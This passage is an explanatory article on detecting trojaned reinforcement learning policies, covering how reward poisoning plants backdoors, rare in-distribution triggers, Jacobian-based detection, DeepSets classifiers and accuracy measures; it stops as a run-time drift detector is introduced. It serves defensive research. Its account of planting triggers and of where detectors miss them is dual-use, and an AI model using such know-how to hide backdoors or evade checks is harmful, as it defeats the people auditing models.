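# Detecting trojaned neural network policies from how they choose actions

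## What a trojaned policy is and what a detector must decide

A trojaned policy is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that behaves normally until it observes a particular pattern and then acts as an attacker intended. The pattern is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called the trojan. Many papers use "backdoor" instead of "trojan".

Organisations often run networks that a contractor trained or that they downloaded from a public repository. Whoever controlled the training could have planted a trojan, and ordinary testing is unlikely to expose it because the testers do not know the trigger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors for this situation. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall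 and colleagues, 2026), describes work on image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning policies.

Some detectors for trojaned policies analyze the network's weights, some analyze its internal activations while it runs, and some search for the trigger. Others examine how the policy turns observations into preferences over actions, which a trojan must eventually affect.

### How a policy chooses actions

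Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step, the program receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward from that run is the return. The policy is the part of the program that maps each observation to a preference over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights until the average return is high.

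One example is LavaWorld, a small environment from the TrojAI programme, in which the policy steers a figure across a grid from the top-left corner to a green goal square in the bottom-right. A row or column of orange "lava" squares crosses the grid with a single gap in it, and the positions of the line and the gap change at random between episodes. The policy receives only the 7x7 block of squares in front of the figure (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, *Backdoors in DRL*, 2025). Three numbers for each square encode its type, its colour and some state information, so an observation is a 7x7x3 array of 147 whole numbers. The policy has three actions: move forward, rotate left and rotate right.

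LavaWorld adapts a task from MiniGrid, a public collection of grid environments. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an episode of that task ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into lava or runs out of time. Reaching the goal at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, where *T* is the maximum number of steps, and every other outcome gives 0. If *T* is 100, a policy that reaches the goal at step 20 receives 0.82, and one that reaches it at step 80 receives 0.28. Because only the step that reaches the goal gives a reward, that reward is also the episode's return.

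The network's last layer produces one raw score for each action, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for forward, left and right give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a detector that reads logits has slightly more information than one that reads probabilities. The term "action preferences" covers both logits and probabilities.

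Many policies also output a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come from the current situation. In this actor-critic design, the "actor" produces the logits and the "critic" produces the value estimate. The LavaWorld networks have three actor outputs and one critic output. The critic matters mostly during training. When an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the training algorithm raises the probability of that action in similar situations, and it lowers the probability when the action leads to less. A finished policy can run without its critic, and a supplier might not include it.

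### The two requirements

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a trojaned policy by two conditions. Let *x* be a trigger-free observation, meaning one that does not contain the trigger, and let *f*(*x*) be the same observation with the trigger inserted. Write π(·|*x*) for the full list of action probabilities that a policy π assigns when it observes *x*. Then a trojaned policy satisfies

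π_trojaned(·|*x*) ≈ π_clean(·|*x*)

π_trojaned(·|*f*(*x*)) ≈ π_target(·|*f*(*x*))

A trojaned policy behaves like a clean policy (one trained for the same task without interference) unless the observation contains the trigger, in which case it follows the attacker's target behaviour.

The target behaviour differs between attacks. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is one fixed action, whatever the circumstances. It can also be random actions, or play that loses a game as quickly as possible. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) defines the attacker's aim more broadly, as to lower the return whenever the trigger is present. In LavaWorld, the target behaviour is to walk into the lava.

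Papers agree less about what "matches a clean policy" should mean. The condition in *BehaviorGuard* compares action probabilities, while *Adversarial Inception* compares only expected returns, which is a looser test. For example, two policies can cross the LavaWorld grid by different routes of equal length and collect the same return, even though they prefer different actions at many squares. An attacker who satisfies only the looser test may therefore leave differences in action preferences for a detector to find, and Yu and colleagues claim that such differences are inevitable. However, two clean policies that started training from different random weights will also differ in some of the actions they prefer, so a difference from one particular clean policy is weak evidence of a trojan.

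*TrojDRL* (2019), by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, gives a third condition, that a clean policy should perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Without this condition, any input that confuses every policy would count as a trigger. The condition separates trojans from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed after training to make an untampered network fail. The separation is difficult in practice. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because detectors flagged networks that were just bad at part of their task. A network that fails on some input looks much the same whether an attacker or poor training caused the failure. The TrojAI evaluators tried to reduce the confusion by making their test networks as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could.

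### How altered rewards produce a trojan

Kiourti and colleagues were the first to demonstrate trojaned reinforcement learning policies, using six Atari video games. The trigger was a small patch of pixels in the corner of the screen. During training, they inserted the patch into a small share of the observations and changed the corresponding rewards. In policies with a fixed target action, the patch produced that action 99% to 100% of the time.

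Their results for the game Breakout illustrate both requirements. With the trigger on screen, three trojaned policies lost a life after 20 to 26 frames on average, while a clean policy lasted 723. Without the trigger, the trojaned policies lasted between 621 and 741 frames and the clean policy lasted 613. These last differences are well within the spread between games, which was several hundred frames.

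An attacker can implant a trojan by altering rewards because the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever actions precede reward, and has no other information about what the policy is for. In LavaWorld, the evaluators left the rewards unchanged in ordinary episodes. In episodes with the trigger, entering lava earned the reward normally given for reaching the goal, again with a deduction for time, and reaching the goal earned nothing. A network trained on both kinds of episode learns to use the trigger to tell which reward rule applies. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) describes this process as ordinary multitask learning in which one of the two tasks is the attacker's. Altering rewards is a common way to implant a trojan but not the only one. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) demonstrates an attack that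 leaves the rewards unchanged.

Ashcraft and colleagues measured how well the LavaWorld policies meet the two requirements. Among policies with a convolutional network, a design common in image processing, 60 clean ones reached the goal in 98% of episodes. Sixty trojaned ones reached it in 99% of episodes without the trigger and walked into lava in 98% of episodes with it. A tester who counted successes in the ordinary environment would have had no reason to prefer the clean policies.

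These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works, because the researchers kept only policies that had learned the intended behaviour. Over a larger set of training runs, 242 of 450 trojaned LavaWorld policies reached 95% success on the attacker's task. On the ordinary task, 419 of the 450 reached that level, compared with 415 of 450 clean policies. The trojan therefore failed in almost half of the runs, but trying to plant it did almost no harm to normal performance. An attacker can train several policies and deliver one in which the trojan worked.

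### Kinds of trigger

The LavaWorld trigger is crude. It adds a constant to every number in the observation or multiplies every number by a constant. This gives the network inputs that the environment would not produce. An attacker can insert the trigger only with access to the signal between the sensor and the network.

Ashcraft and Karra drew attention to a more practical alternative, the in-distribution trigger, which is a pattern found in observations that the unaltered environment can produce. Their example is a version of the lava task with three extra lava squares, which sometimes form a cross or a "T" with the main line. They trained a policy to walk into that shape. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the shape, and it entered the shape in 94 of 100 episodes where it saw one. An attacker could activate a trigger like this by moving objects in front of a robot,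 without access to its electronics.

An in-distribution trigger has to be rare, because a common pattern would set off the trojan during normal use. That would lower the policy's ordinary performance and might reveal the attack before deployment. Rare triggers are easy to design. In one TrojAI environment, the trigger is a combination of colours on nine wall squares. Each square can be one of six colours, so there are 10,077,696 combinations, and someone watching random episodes is unlikely to see the trigger.

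Triggers also differ in how long they last. Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, which appear in a single observation, from sequential triggers, which span several time steps. In games with more than one player, a sequential trigger can be a series of moves by an opponent, each of which may be legal and unremarkable. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a method for finding and neutralising trojans, treats the trigger as such a series.

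Triggers that unfold over time are harder to classify as natural or unnatural. Ashcraft and colleagues built an environment where the trigger is two drifting obstacles that keep fixed positions relative to a wheeled robot. Any single snapshot of this formation could arise by chance, but a long run of them almost never would. Ashcraft and colleagues count the trigger as in-distribution because their policies see one observation at a time, and they leave open whether it would also count as in-distribution for policies with memory.

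A filter for strange-looking inputs might well catch the LavaWorld trigger but would be unlikely to catch the lava cross. This is a good reason to study what the policy does with an observation rather than how the observation looks.

### Is the policy trojaned, or is a trigger active now?

Research on trojan detection covers two tasks, and results for one are easily mistaken for results for the other. Policy-level detection determines whether a given policy contains a trojan, with one verdict per policy, normally before deployment. Run-time detection determines whether a trigger is active while the policy is operating, with a verdict for every time step or every episode.

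Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, work on policy-level detection. They use discrepancies in how a policy evaluates observations to decide whether it is trojaned. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, work on run-time detection. They aim to identify each compromised time step as it happens, so that somebody can stop the harmful action. *BehaviorGuard* falls between the two. Its stated goal is to determine whether a policy contains a trojan, but it scores and flags a single run, so the meaning of a flag depends on whether the trigger was present in that run.

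If a run-time detector correctly reports an active trigger, the policy must be trojaned, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that the policy is clean. A trojaned LavaWorld policy could walk to the goal in a thousand trigger-free episodes, and a perfect run-time detector would report nothing in any of them. A correct policy-level verdict of "trojaned" is enough reason to reject the policy, but it does not identify the trigger or when it will appear.

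Errors also have different consequences for policy-level and run-time detectors. A policy-level false alarm makes someone discard a good policy once. A run-time detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of time steps will interrupt a clean policy about five times in every 500-step episode, which may be intolerable in a vehicle.

### What the defender has to work with

How hard detection is depends heavily on what the defender is allowed to have, and the papers assume very different things.

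The most generous assumption is that the defender has the weights and can therefore compute anything about the network, including its activations and the sensitivity of its outputs to small changes in the input. TrojAI was designed around a buyer who receives a complete network but had no view of its training. At the other extreme, the policy is a black box that accepts observations and returns actions. The term "black box" is ambiguous, because the defender may see the action probabilities or only the chosen action, and the difference matters a good deal. *BehaviorGuard* requires the probabilities. Guo and Huang work from pairs of observations and actions, and assume no access to the weights or the value network.

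A black-box defender usually needs a clean environment in which to record how the policy behaves without a trigger. Guo and Huang assume one, as does *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which protects policies that control mobile radio networks and suggests collecting a few trusted episodes in a closed test cell. The assumption is safest when the trigger is artificial, because an in-distribution trigger could appear in the clean environment by chance, although its rarity makes this unlikely.

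Some detectors also need reference policies, which are policies known to be clean or trojaned, to learn to tell the two apart. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a data release by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies 238 of these for LavaWorld, and the evaluators withheld two more sets of the same size for testing. A company that has bought one policy for a warehouse robot has no such labelled set. To make one, it would have to train dozens of policies and plant trojans of its own choosing. A few later rounds of TrojAI came closer to this situation by releasing only one clean and one trojaned model for training.

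Finally, the defender may be able to observe rewards. *Plan2Cleanse* looks for the trigger by searching for the sequence of opponent actions that lowers the policy's reward the most. This requires a simulator in which the defender can play the opponent, and a trojan that lowers the measured reward. Yu and colleagues point out that rewards can look normal while a trojan is active.

### Measuring accuracy

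Most detectors output a score, and someone must then decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Suppose a detector assigns each of eight policies a probability of being trojaned. The four trojaned policies receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four clean ones receive 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The true positive rate is the share of trojaned cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four trojaned policies and one of the four clean ones, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and keeps the true positive rate at 75%. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four trojaned policies, with a false positive rate of 25%.

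ROC-AUC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned policy scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The eight policies form 16 pairs of one trojaned and one clean policy. The trojaned policy scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.4 and the clean policy scores 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

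Cross-entropy measures how accurate the stated probabilities themselves are. For each case the penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, and the cross-entropy is the average penalty. The penalty for a trojaned policy is 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 0.92 if its score is 0.4. The average over the eight policies is 0.40. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.693.

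A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it divided all eight scores by ten, the ranking would not change, so the ROC-AUC would stay at 0.94. But the cross-entropy would rise to 1.37, about twice what it would be for answering 50% every time, because the scores would now imply that every policy is almost certainly clean. Confident mistakes add especially large losses. For example, a trojaned policy with a score of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 by itself.

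TrojAI ran into this problem. It began with cross-entropy as its main measure, and Reese and colleagues write that the early detectors were often right but output poorly calibrated probabilities. Teams worked hard on calibration and learned to clip extreme probabilities to avoid the heaviest penalties. The programme eventually changed its main measure to ROC-AUC.

ROC-AUC does not account for how common trojans are. About half of the models in the TrojAI collections were trojaned. Suppose instead that a repository holds 1,000 policies and four of them are trojaned. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example would be expected to flag three of the four, along with 249 clean policies. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct, even though the ROC-AUC would still be 0.94.

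The meaning of an ROC-AUC also depends on what counts as a case. Guo and Huang report an average ROC-AUC of 0.856 for triggers that alter the observation, where each case is a time step. For a policy-level detector, each case is a whole policy, so the same figure would not measure its ability to pick out the moment of an attack.

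## Measuring how action preferences respond to small changes in an observation

A trojaned policy can match a clean one in every trigger-free episode and still respond differently to small changes in the observation. Acharya and colleagues use these differences to tell whether a policy is trojaned. Their detector records trigger-free observations and calculates how strongly each of the policy's outputs depends on each number in them. A second neural network, trained on clean and trojaned reference policies, then classifies the policy from these results. The defender needs the policy's weights but does not need to know the trigger.

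### The Jacobian

Suppose that one number in the observation rises by a tiny amount ε and the logit for moving forward falls by 4ε. The derivative of that logit with respect to that number is then −4. The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives, with a row for each output *z*ᵢ and a column for each input *x*ⱼ:

*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*z*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ

A LavaWorld policy has 147 inputs, three logits and one value estimate, so its Jacobian has 4 × 147 = 588 entries. The entries usually change from one observation to the next because a neural network is nonlinear. Standard software computes each row with one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, so four passes are enough for one observation. Researchers often call these derivatives attributions because they attribute an output to particular inputs.

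A policy with two inputs and two actions shows what the Jacobian can reveal. Let *L* be 1 if there is lava directly ahead and 0 if there is not, and let *T* be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The logits of a clean policy are

forward = 1 − 4*L*, turn = 2*L*

and those of a trojaned policy are

forward = 1 − 4*L* + 8*T*, turn = 2*L*

The table lists the logits and the resulting probability of moving forward in all four situations.

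| Lava ahead (*L*) | Trigger (*T*) | Clean: forward, turn | Clean: probability of forward | Trojaned: forward, turn | Trojaned: probability of forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 73% | 1, 0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | −3, 2 | 0.7% | −3, 2 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 73% | 9, 0 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | −3, 2 | 0.7% | 5, 2 | 95% |

With lava ahead and the trigger present, the trojaned policy walks into the lava 95% of the time. Without the trigger, the two policies have exactly the same logits, so no amount of trigger-free testing would distinguish them by their actions. But the derivative of the forward logit with respect to *T* is 0 in the clean policy and 8 in the trojaned one, even when *T* is 0. A defender can therefore find a difference by calculating the Jacobian on a trigger-free observation.

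Real policies are harder to read because no input is labeled "trigger", and the LavaWorld trigger changes all 147 numbers at once. If it adds a constant *b* to each number, the Jacobian predicts that a logit will change by *b* times the sum of that logit's row. This prediction holds only for small changes, but the LavaWorld triggers are large. Ashcraft and colleagues drew *b* at random between 20 and 200, or multiplied the observation by a factor between 10 and 24. They also wrapped the results around at 256, so 260 became 4. A derivative at an ordinary observation provides very little direct information about a point so far away. If the Jacobian nevertheless reveals a LavaWorld trojan, it is probably because learning the trojan also changed how the policy responds to ordinary observations.

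### Policies that behave alike but have different derivatives

Because softmax ignores any amount added to all the logits, logit derivatives can differ between policies that behave identically. Consider a third policy:

forward = 1 − 4*L* + 8*T*, turn = 2*L* + 8*T*

The difference between this policy's logits is 1 − 6*L*, the same as for the clean policy. Its action probabilities therefore match the clean policy's in all four situations, and the trigger does not affect its actions. Yet the derivative of its forward logit with respect to *T* is 8, as in the trojaned policy. A detector that flagged every large derivative of the forward logit would wrongly flag this policy.

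Shared terms like this are likely in practice. The policy's actions, and hence its rewards, depend only on the probabilities, so training is unlikely to remove a term that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two clean policies that started from different random weights can end up with different shared terms.

One remedy is to subtract from each column of the Jacobian its average over the actions. The *T* column of the trojaned policy then changes from 8 for forward and 0 for turn to 4 and −4. The *T* column of the third policy changes from 8 and 8 to 0 and 0, the same as in the clean policy.

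Another remedy is to differentiate the probabilities instead of the logits. By the chain rule,

∂*p*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ = *p*ᵢ (*J*ᵢⱼ − Σₖ *p*ₖ*J*ₖⱼ)

and any shared term cancels inside the brackets. The disadvantage is that these derivatives become tiny when the policy is confident. For the trojaned policy, the derivative of the forward probability with respect to *T* is 1.57 on open floor and only 0.05 in front of lava, where the policy is almost certain to turn. The trojan does its damage in front of lava, and that is where the signal is about 30 times weaker. The logit derivative is 8 in both places.

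Acharya and colleagues' detector uses the logits. Its classifier receives the derivatives of all the logits, so it could learn to compare them and discard what they have in common, but it has to learn this from a limited number of reference policies.

The same algebra helps a defender who has the action probabilities but not the weights. Because ln *p*ᵢ − ln *p*ⱼ = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ, the defender can compute every difference between logits from the probabilities. The defender could then change one number in the observation at a time and record how the differences move, which would take 147 extra queries per LavaWorld observation. This would approximate the part of the Jacobian that affects behaviour, but only roughly. LavaWorld inputs are whole numbers, and many are codes for a type of square or a colour, so a change of one unit can turn one kind of square into another.

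The critic's value estimate does not have the softmax problem. It is a single number on the same scale as the reward, so its derivatives are easier to compare between policies. However, a finished policy does not use it to choose actions, so an attacker could retrain or replace the critic before delivery without weakening the trojan, as long as the layers the actor uses stayed the same.

### Why a trojan might show up without its trigger

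The two-input example assumes that the trojan is a separate term that does not affect the rest of the policy. Acharya and colleagues hypothesize that a trojan also distorts the policy's estimate of the consequences of ordinary situations. For example, if a policy assigns a high value to a position from which it is about to enter lava, somebody may have manipulated its training to make lava attractive. Because the hypothesis is not specific to any trigger, they expected one detector to work for many triggers and environments.

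The way evaluators train trojaned policies makes this plausible. Ashcraft and colleagues trained each trojaned LavaWorld policy in ten copies of the environment at once, eight ordinary and two with the trigger. Training therefore fitted a single set of weights to both the ordinary rewards and the altered ones, which rewarded entering lava. If the network separates the two cases imperfectly, the altered rewards will weaken its avoidance of lava in general. In the two-input example, the coefficient of *L* in the forward logit might be −3 instead of −4. The policy would still turn away from lava almost every time, so its success rate would hardly change, but its Jacobian would be different.

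A figure illustrates the hypothesis by mapping how parts of the observation affect two policies' choice of action in one LavaWorld situation. The trojaned policy has no negative attributions against moving into the lava.

This raises a puzzle, because trojaned LavaWorld policies do avoid lava when the trigger is absent. How can a policy avoid lava if nothing in its attributions counts against entering it? One possible answer is the shared term again. Adding 4*L* to both logits of the clean policy gives

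forward = 1, turn = 6*L*

The forward logit no longer depends on lava, but the policy still turns away from lava with the same probability because lava raises the logit for turning. If the maps show derivatives of individual logits, a clean policy could also produce a map without negative attributions. The figure therefore illustrates the idea, but the evidence for it has to come from the detector's accuracy over many policies.

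The example also shows why the choice of observations matters. Suppose that the trigger makes lava attractive but has no effect on open floor:

forward = 1 − 4*L* + 8*LT*, turn = 2*L*

The behaviour at *L* = *T* = 1 is the same as before, with a forward logit of 5 and a turn logit of 2. The derivative with respect to *T* is now 8*L*, which is 8 in front of lava but 0 on open floor, so a defender who sampled only open floor would find nothing. Observations from situations close to failure are likely to be the most informative. LavaWorld has many of them because the policy must pass through a gap in a line of lava to reach the goal, but in other environments a competent policy may rarely come close to failing. One proposed improvement is to use trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that produces the attacker's behaviour, to find more near-failure situations where the Jacobian can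 be calculated. Some triggers would still have a derivative of zero at every trigger-free observation, for instance if the network responds only once *T* passes a threshold.

### Classifying a set of observations

To examine a policy, the defender first runs it in the unaltered environment and records what it observes. For each recorded observation, the defender calculates the Jacobian of the logits and the value estimate, and writes its entries out as one long list. The detector also uses the entropy of the action probabilities:

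*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy measures how undecided the policy is. It is 0 when one action is certain and ln 3, or about 1.10, when three actions are equally likely. The Jacobian describes only how the outputs would change, so entropy adds information about their current values. In the two-input example, the clean policy's Jacobian is the same everywhere, but its entropy is 0.58 on open floor and 0.04 in front of lava.

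For a LavaWorld policy, each observation gives a list of 589 numbers, one of which is an entropy value. The set of these lists represents the policy, and the classifier must turn it into a single probability that the policy is trojaned.

The classifier's output should not depend on the order of the observations. Ten observations can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, all describing the same policy. An ordinary network with a fixed slot for each observation could give a different output for each order. It would have to learn that order is irrelevant from only a few hundred reference policies. It might also learn coincidences in the training data, such as a tendency for the fifth observation from trojaned policies to contain a wall.

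For the LavaWorld policies, the time order of observations in an episode contains little useful information beyond the route through the grid. Their outputs depend only on the current observation, so the Jacobian at a given observation is the same whenever it occurs. In Colorful Memory, another of the TrojAI environments, Ashcraft and colleagues used networks that carry information from one time step to the next, so the same observation can have different Jacobians depending on what came before.

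Acharya and colleagues' classifier uses an architecture called DeepSets, which Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, designed for inputs that have no order. A DeepSets network has the form

*F*(*X*) = ρ( Σ φ(*x*) ), with the sum running over every *x* in the set *X*

Here *x* stands for the list of features from one observation. The network φ processes each list separately, using the same weights. A second network ρ then converts the sum of the results into the output. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the output does not depend on the order of the observations.

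As a simple example, suppose φ outputs 1 if lava has an unusually weak effect on the policy's preference for moving forward, and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the number of suspicious observations, and ρ converts that number into a probability. In a real detector, φ outputs many numbers for each observation, and training determines what they measure.

Zaheer and colleagues proved that, when the elements come from a countable collection, every function that ignores order can be written in this form for a suitable φ and ρ. For elements made of real numbers, they proved this only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured that it holds in general. A later survey, *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), gives the fixed-size result in terms of approximation: a function of this form can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function that ignores order. So, for a fixed number of observations,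 the architecture removes the irrelevant information about order and need not lose anything else. Whether a particular classifier finds a good φ and ρ still depends on its size and on the reference policies.

Zaheer and colleagues also found that the architecture works well on larger sets than those it was trained on. They trained networks to add up sets of at most ten digits, then tested them on sets of up to 100. DeepSets was much more accurate on the large sets than two kinds of recurrent network, which process the digits as a sequence. In another experiment, they used DeepSets to recognise three-dimensional objects from sets of points on their surfaces. Accuracy was about 82% with 100 points per object and 90% with 5,000. These tasks are very different from trojan detection, but the results suggest that a defender can benefit from collecting more observations.

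How the φ values are combined across observations matters if only a few observations are revealing. Suppose that 3 out of 200 observations produce a φ of 1 and the rest produce 0. The sum is 3, the average is 0.015 and the maximum is 1. The three revealing observations barely raise the average. They raise the maximum to 1, but so would a single false positive. The sum reflects how many revealing observations there are, but it tends to grow with the total number of observations, so the defender would need to use a similar number for every policy.

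### Accuracy on LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld

The detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the TrojAI programme's LavaWorld policies when it had enough trigger-free observations from extended episodes. It reached 0.98 on a second environment, Randomized LavaWorld, without any tuning for it. The Randomized LavaWorld round had 296 policies. If about half were trojaned, an ROC-AUC of 0.98 measured on all of them would have a standard error of almost 0.01, so the difference between the two results is too small to show that the detector did worse on the second environment.

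The second result is more interesting because the two environments use very different triggers. Randomized LavaWorld replaces the line of lava with ten lava squares in random positions. Ashcraft and colleagues built two triggers for it, a cross of five lava squares and an arrow of three. Both are in-distribution, since random placement could produce either shape. The target behaviour is also narrower, because the trojaned policy must enter a lava square that belongs to the trigger, whereas in LavaWorld it may enter any lava square.

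The networks also differed between the two environments. In both, Ashcraft and colleagues used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The convolutional network for LavaWorld has three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 64 channels, followed by an actor and a critic with two layers of 64 units each. The Randomized LavaWorld version has the same convolutional layers, but its actor and critic each have a single layer of 144 units. The fully connected networks were also larger in Randomized LavaWorld, and the researchers trained the new policies with a different software library. A detector tuned to the peculiarities of one set of networks would probably have done badly on the other. This supports Acharya and colleagues' claim that their approach transfers to new environments and modified architectures.

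The release schedule made this kind of transfer useful. In *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told participants that they would receive only one example policy at first, and more training data once leaderboard scores stopped improving. Nobody can train a classifier on a single example, so teams initially had to reuse a detector from elsewhere or train their own reference policies.

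The transfer was also easier because both environments give the policy a 7x7x3 observation and the same three actions, so the Jacobian has the same 588 entries with the same meanings. A classifier built for that format cannot accept a policy with a different number of inputs or actions. Modified Safety Gymnasium, another TrojAI environment, differs even more. Its policies steer a wheeled robot using distance readings and continuous motor commands, so they do not have one logit for each of a few actions. The defender would have to differentiate other outputs and train a new classifier. The word "universal" in the paper's title therefore applies more to the signature than to any one trained detector.

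High accuracy also does not confirm the hypothesis about misjudged consequences, because clean and trojaned policies differ in other ways. Ashcraft and colleagues trained a clean LavaWorld policy until it reached the goal in 98% of episodes. A trojaned policy also had to learn to enter lava in more than 95% of episodes with the trigger, which probably took longer. It had to process much larger inputs too, because the LavaWorld trigger produces values of up to 255. Either difference could alter the derivatives. NIST generated the LavaWorld policies for TrojAI and lists five of the same researchers as co-authors of the release, so those policies were probably trained in a similar way.

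The result on Randomized LavaWorld makes the large inputs an unlikely explanation, since its triggers are ordinary lava squares. The longer training is still a possible explanation. A good control would be clean policies trained for just as long on a harmless second task, such as stopping at a blue square when a certain pattern appears. If the detector flagged those policies too, it would be detecting the extra task rather than the attacker's distortion of rewards.

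### Origins in image classification

Attribution had already been used to find trojans in image classifiers. A trojaned classifier labels ordinary images correctly but assigns images with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) looked for traces of this behaviour using only ordinary images. Two of them, Anirban Roy and Susmit Jha, later worked on the detector for policies.

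The method first measures how much each neuron in the network's second-to-last layer contributes, for each image, to a class that the network did not choose. The researchers call this contribution a counterfactual attribution. For every class, they average these attributions over the ordinary images and rank the neurons. In a trojaned network, the neurons that respond to the trigger also respond to some ordinary features, so they rank high for the attacker's class even though no image contains the trigger. The researchers call them ghost neurons.

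The next step is to set the highest-ranked neurons, a few at a time, to twice the largest activation found in the layer and measure the network's accuracy on the ordinary images. In a trojaned network, accuracy collapses after a small number of neurons because activating them has much the same effect as showing the trigger. Accuracy declines more gradually in a clean network. The accuracy curves for all the classes then go to a classifier, which combines the classes by taking the maximum. Like DeepSets, the classifier ignores the order of its inputs, which here are classes instead of observations, and it can handle networks with different numbers of classes.

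Sikka and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why so few neurons are involved. An attacker wants the trojan to work even if the trigger looks slightly different each time, as it would in front of a real camera. In a simplified network with two classes, they showed that training for this robustness concentrates the attributions on a small set of features. Making the trigger reliable therefore makes the trojan easier to find.

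The method for policies differentiates the outputs with respect to the observation itself, rather than activating neurons artificially. It also does not measure accuracy, which would require a correct answer for each observation. An image has a correct label, but several actions may be equally good at a given moment in an episode. Kiourti and colleagues found in 2019 that, because of such differences, leading methods for trojaned classifiers did not extend to reinforcement learning. One of these methods was Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that changes the label of any image.

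The form of attribution also affects whether a trojan is visible. One common version multiplies each derivative by the current value of the input or neuron. For the trojaned policy in the two-input example, this would give the trigger an attribution of 8 × 0 = 0 on every trigger-free observation and hide the trojan, although the derivative itself is still 8. Multiplication is less harmful in Sikka and colleagues' method because ghost neurons are partly active on ordinary images. Sikka and colleagues compared multiplication with integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. The two performed about equally well on three of the four collections of networks. On the fourth, where the networks had been hardened against adversarial examples, multiplication had an ROC-AUC of 0.66 and integrated gradients 0.72.

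Accuracy fell as the networks became more varied. With integrated gradients, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on 810 classifiers of handwritten digits and 0.89 on the first TrojAI round, which had 1,000 networks of three architectures. Its ROC-AUC dropped to 0.75 and 0.72 on the next two rounds, which had 23 architectures and more kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on the same four collections. A later version of the study, also titled *Detecting Trojaned DNNs using counterfactual attributions*, reports gains of 5.8 percentage points over detectors based on adversarial attacks and 23.5% over those that reconstruct the trigger.

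Sikka and colleagues then varied one property of the trojan at a time. The ROC-AUC was 0.83 for triggers covering a small patch of the image and 0.65 for colour filters covering the whole image. The trojan's selectivity had the largest effect. The ROC-AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on images of every class, 0.63 when it worked on only two classes, and 0.55, barely better than guessing, when it worked on one.

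These findings apply only partly to policies. The LavaWorld trigger alters the whole observation, much like a colour filter, yet the detector for policies was almost perfect. The LavaWorld policies all perform one task with similar networks, and this uniformity may have made up for the diffuse trigger. The effect of selectivity is more worrying. The LavaWorld trojan is about as unselective as a trojan can be, because the trigger changes the policy's goal wherever the agent is in the grid. A trojan that acted only in one rare situation might leave a much fainter trace in the Jacobians, as the single-class trojans did in the image classifiers.

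Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) used attribution for run-time detection instead. Their method calculates how much each feature of an incoming image contributed to the network's prediction and tests statistically whether the pattern is abnormal. It distinguished images containing a trigger from ordinary ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.96, without assuming anything about the trigger's appearance. Doing the equivalent for a policy would mean calculating a Jacobian at every time step, which requires access to the weights for as long as the policy is in use.

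## Tracking drift in action probabilities while the policy runs

BehaviorGuard compares the action probabilities of a running policy with their averages in clean runs, and needs neither the policy's weights nor a Jacobian. It calculates a drift score at every time step and combines the scores from a run into a verdict. It can also replace suspicious actions before they take effect. Yu and colleagues presented the method at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2026. They designed it for defenders who have obtained a finished policy and lack the resources to retrain it.

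### The drift score

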